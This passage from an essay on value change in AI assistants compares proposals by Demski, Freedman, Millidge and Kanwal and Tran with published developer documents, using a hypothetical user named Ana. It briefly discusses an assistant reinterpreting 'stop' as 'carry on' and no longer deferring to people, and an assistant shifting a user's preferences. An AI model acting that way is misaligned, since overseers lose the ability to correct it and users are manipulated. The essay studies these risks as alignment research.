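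An assistant that may reinterpret anything could decide that Ana means "carry on" when she says "stop". Demski therefore also requires that it can never entirely ignore people, and admits that the two demands are in tension. This risk is another form of fully updated deference, since a learner that can revise everything can also revise its reasons for listening to people.

Demski's first attempt at a mechanism used *quantilizers*. A quantilizer ranks a range of fairly safe options and picks at random from the top few percent, rather than always taking the best, so that a mistake in the ranking does limited damage. In the sketch, other quantilizers choose the ranking, the safe range and the percentage, further quantilizers choose the inputs to those, and so on without end. To make this manageable, Demski looks for a mixture of quantilizers that would keep choosing the same mixture.

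Demski acknowledges two problems with the sketch. The system translates each piece of feedback into an adjustment only once and can't reinterpret it later. A harmful chooser present at the start could pick successors that look innocent but carry its flaws, then drop out of the mixture before anyone could object to it. The system would also need enormous computing power.

*Pointing at Normativity*, the series of posts that grew out of this work, later moved towards something more like the markets of logical induction. Some traders in such a market make predictions for profit, while others spend money to push prices towards what they have observed. Demski argues that there is no sharp line between the two, and calls what both contribute *judgements*. If evidence is only another judgement, the system can learn to discount it just as it can a prediction. This is a promising way to make feedback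 reinterpretable, but Demski has published only requirements, arguments and sketches, and nobody has turned them into a working assistant.

Perhaps nobody needs to design an AI specially for this. People are not very good at giving advice about advice about advice, and they often miss things in the abstract that would be obvious in a concrete case. Language models have also picked up some of these abilities without being specially designed for them. Their training method may treat each rating as a noisy report of a fixed preference, but the trained model takes instructions in context and can apply "you take me too literally" to later requests. That gives Ana a good deal of what she would ask for, but no assurance about how the model will take her next correction.

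### Re-electing the jury

On the successive-values view, the assistant can simply measure Ana's values again, without working out what she was aiming at in both her old and new judgments. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to do this for a whole society that takes few resources. Freedman worries about value lock-in. If the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 had succeeded in building AI and given it their own values, people who relied on it today would be living under the moral consensus of that time.

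Under this method, developers first use a large body of people's choices to find a few dimensions along which values vary, and describe each person by how much weight they give each dimension. These personal models then form a jury. When the AI has to answer a contested question, it drafts several answers, each juror ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Every so often, developers add new people to the jury by asking them a small number of questions and working out their weights on the same dimensions, which doesn't require retraining the AI.

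Since nobody can survey the future, Freedman tested this on simulated people from the past. Each person gave a weight to six dimensions that psychologists use to describe moral outlooks: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Three-quarters of the simulated 16th-century population were traditionalists, who gave authority an average weight of 1.2 and equality −1.0. Seventy percent of the 21st-century population were progressives, who averaged −0.4 for authority and 1.2 for equality. The 20th-century population was split evenly between traditionalists and liberals.

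With about twenty comparisons per person, the fitted models ranked pairs of answers as the person's true weights would have done 86 to 91 percent of the time. Juries of thirty then voted on gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. These were the most frequent winners on gender equality, by the number of the answer:

| Jury | Plurality | Instant runoff | Borda count | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
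| 16th century | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20th century | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 21st century | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All three mixed | 6 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

With the mixed jury, drawn from different periods, the winner depended on the voting rule. The 16th century's answer won under plurality and instant runoff, which count first choices, while the 20th century's won under Borda and Copeland, which also use how people rank the other options. The 21st century's favourite didn't win under any of these rules, and the vote on marriage went the same way. Such a jury needs a voting rule, just as Pettigrew's average needed weights for a person's different selves, and the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of weights.

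The experiment shows that a few answers can be enough to place a person on dimensions already known to fit her. It can't show that the method would have followed real moral change, because Freedman wrote the weights for each century by hand, so the centuries were bound to differ, and there were only three questions.

Freedman also proves a limit on how far the jury can lag behind. If developers survey people at regular intervals and keep the jurors from the last ω surveys, then

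distance between jury and population ≤ fitting error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ / 2

where δ is the most that the population's values can move between surveys. If δ is 0.1, keeping five surveys' worth of jurors adds at most 0.2, and keeping eleven adds at most 0.5. Fewer surveys make the jury more current, but also smaller and less representative.

This guarantee applies only to movement along the dimensions that developers found at the beginning, which stay fixed. If Ana comes home from her year among vegetarians caring about something that no mixture of the six can express, the jury will record the nearest mixture. So even this design has a fixed part, the one that supporters of the open-rule view would most want to change.

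The method also doesn't consider why values change. Freedman says that it works equally well in either direction of time, which made the historical test possible. It would follow a society from the 21st century's values to the 16th's as faithfully as the reverse, and it would follow a society that somebody had drugged. This may be proper for a voting system, since election officials don't ask voters how they formed their opinions, but it is a serious gap for an AI that talks to voters all day and could influence what they think.

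### Fixed limits with an open middle

In August 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge proposed a mixed design in which an AI would enforce a set of constitutional limits and, within them, spread its credence widely over rival moral theories. The limits include keeping decisions reversible where possible, recording why each moral update happened so that people can undo it, preventing any one agent from dominating the rest, guaranteeing basic rights, and leaving people free to do their own moral thinking. Unlike Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the design leaves moral reflection to people, and the AI only protects the conditions for it.

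When new moral data comes in, the AI moves to the credences that fit the data and are otherwise as close as possible to its old ones. The measure of closeness is *relative entropy*. For old credences p and new credences q, it is

D = the sum, over all possibilities, of q × log(q / p)

D is zero if nothing changes and grows as the two sets of credences move apart.

Suppose the new data fixes just one credence, as when the suggestive study raises Ana's credence that fish feel pain from 0.4 to 0.8. Call this claim E, and its new credence c. The distance then splits into three parts:

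D = (distance due to changing E itself) + c × (distance between old and new credences given E) + (1 − c) × (distance between old and new credences given not-E)

The data settles the first part. The other two can't be negative, and both are zero if the conditional credences stay as they were. So the smallest possible change is the one that leaves them alone. That is rigidity, and the result is Jeffrey's rule:

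| | Old credence | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| Fish feel pain, and eating them is wrong | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Fish feel pain, and eating them is fine | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Fish feel no pain, and eating them is wrong | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Fish feel no pain, and eating them is fine | 0.54 | 0.18 |

Her credence that eating fish is wrong comes to 0.58, as before. With natural logarithms, the distance is about 0.33. If she had also raised her credence that eating fish is wrong, given that they feel pain, from 0.7 to 0.9, the distance would have been about 0.43. The rule therefore forbids this additional change unless further data requires it.

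The middle of the design is therefore less open than it looks, because a fixed rule determines how the competing theories gain and lose credence. If Ana thinks for a week about how much suffering counts and changes her conditional credences, the AI can follow her only by treating her conclusion as new moral data. Millidge deliberately keeps that category broad, including people's stated preferences, signs of suffering and philosophical thought experiments. The outcome then depends mostly on what someone decides to count as data, which the mathematics does not specify.

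Millidge would also allow people to revise the updating process, but only on much stronger evidence than an ordinary update needs. That moves the proposal back towards the open-rule view and makes the choice of limits the most consequential one. One limit sets a very high bar for removing anyone from the circle of beings whose interests count, which would reassure people who fear losing their own place in it. But if Ana's society admitted fish to the circle because of a study that turned out to be wrong, the same limit would make the mistake hard to correct. Millidge concedes that detailed limits may lock in a mistake, while loose ones may let values drift into something that people today would reject.

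The approach of Kanwal and Tran puts its limits on the assistant's influence instead. Their constructive alignment has five constraints, of which the one on influence is the most precise. It compares how a person's preferences develop with the assistant and how they would have developed under some baseline, and caps both the gap at any one time and the total. Suppose one could score how much Ana cares about fish from 0 to 100:

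| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the assistant | 40 | 42 | 44 |
| With the assistant | 43 | 50 | 60 |
| Gap | 3 | 8 | 16 |

With a cap of 10 on any month's gap and 20 on the total, the assistant breaks both limits in the third month. It would break them even if it had only shown her sound research, so a cap on the amount of change can't replace a judgment about the quality of that change. A separate constraint forbids the assistant from making her factual beliefs less accurate, but by design it doesn't cover moral disagreement.

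Much depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a teaching assistant's influence might be compared with a human tutor's. They admit that no intervention is a poor baseline for a person whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave others to choose the caps, measures and baseline, and have run no experiments.

### What developers have written down

Companies that build AI assistants have already had to take some position on how an assistant's own values may change. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry, to stay uncertain between moral theories, and to adjust its principles and intuitions in light of each other, which fits the open-rule view. But the constitution also contains a few absolute prohibitions and gives high priority to not undermining human oversight.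 Anthropic wants that priority to hold even if Claude is not persuaded by the reasons for it, which directly addresses fully updated deference. The document as a whole is closest to a mixed design like Millidge's.

The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec leave less to the model's moral judgment. They rank instructions by who gives them, and allow the assistant to pursue only goals that follow from those instructions and from the version of the document it was trained on, not earlier or later versions. When OpenAI changes its mind, it writes a new version and trains models on it. This process is closest to the successive-values view, although OpenAI presumably considers its revisions improvements.

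### Ana's four changes

The designs differ most over the changes that nobody planned for. In this table, someone other than the assistant drugs Ana.

| Design | The study | Thinking about the dog and the cod | The year among vegetarians | The drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-evidence learner | Follows it, by an amount set in advance | Follows it if the starting model allows for learning by thinking | Sorts it into learning and conformity as the model dictates | Ignores it if the model covers drugs; otherwise takes her new requests as evidence |
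| Learning normativity | Follows it | Follows it, and may reread her earlier choices | Follows it provisionally, and may reinterpret it later | Ignores it if earlier feedback taught it to |
| Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, with Ana as the whole jury | Follows it at the next survey | The same | The same | The same |
| Millidge's limits | Follows it by Jeffrey's rule | Follows it if her conclusion counts as moral data | Adds it to the record, and keeps rival views alive | Rejects it as manipulated data |
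| Constructive alignment | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it | Has no clear instruction |

The last cell may be surprising, since constructive alignment is largely about manipulation. Its cap would stop the assistant from drugging Ana. But if a stranger drugs her, she would have been drugged under the baseline too, so the gap is zero and the assistant doesn't exceed the cap by serving her new tastes.

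The fixed learner has a different weakness. It can handle the drug very well if its designer thought about drugs, and Ana's drugged self can't talk it out of this, though she may insist that she has never seen things so clearly. She might succeed with a learner that accepts feedback at every level. She could tell it that its old suspicion of drugs was a prejudice, using the same channel she used when sober to tell it about the pie.
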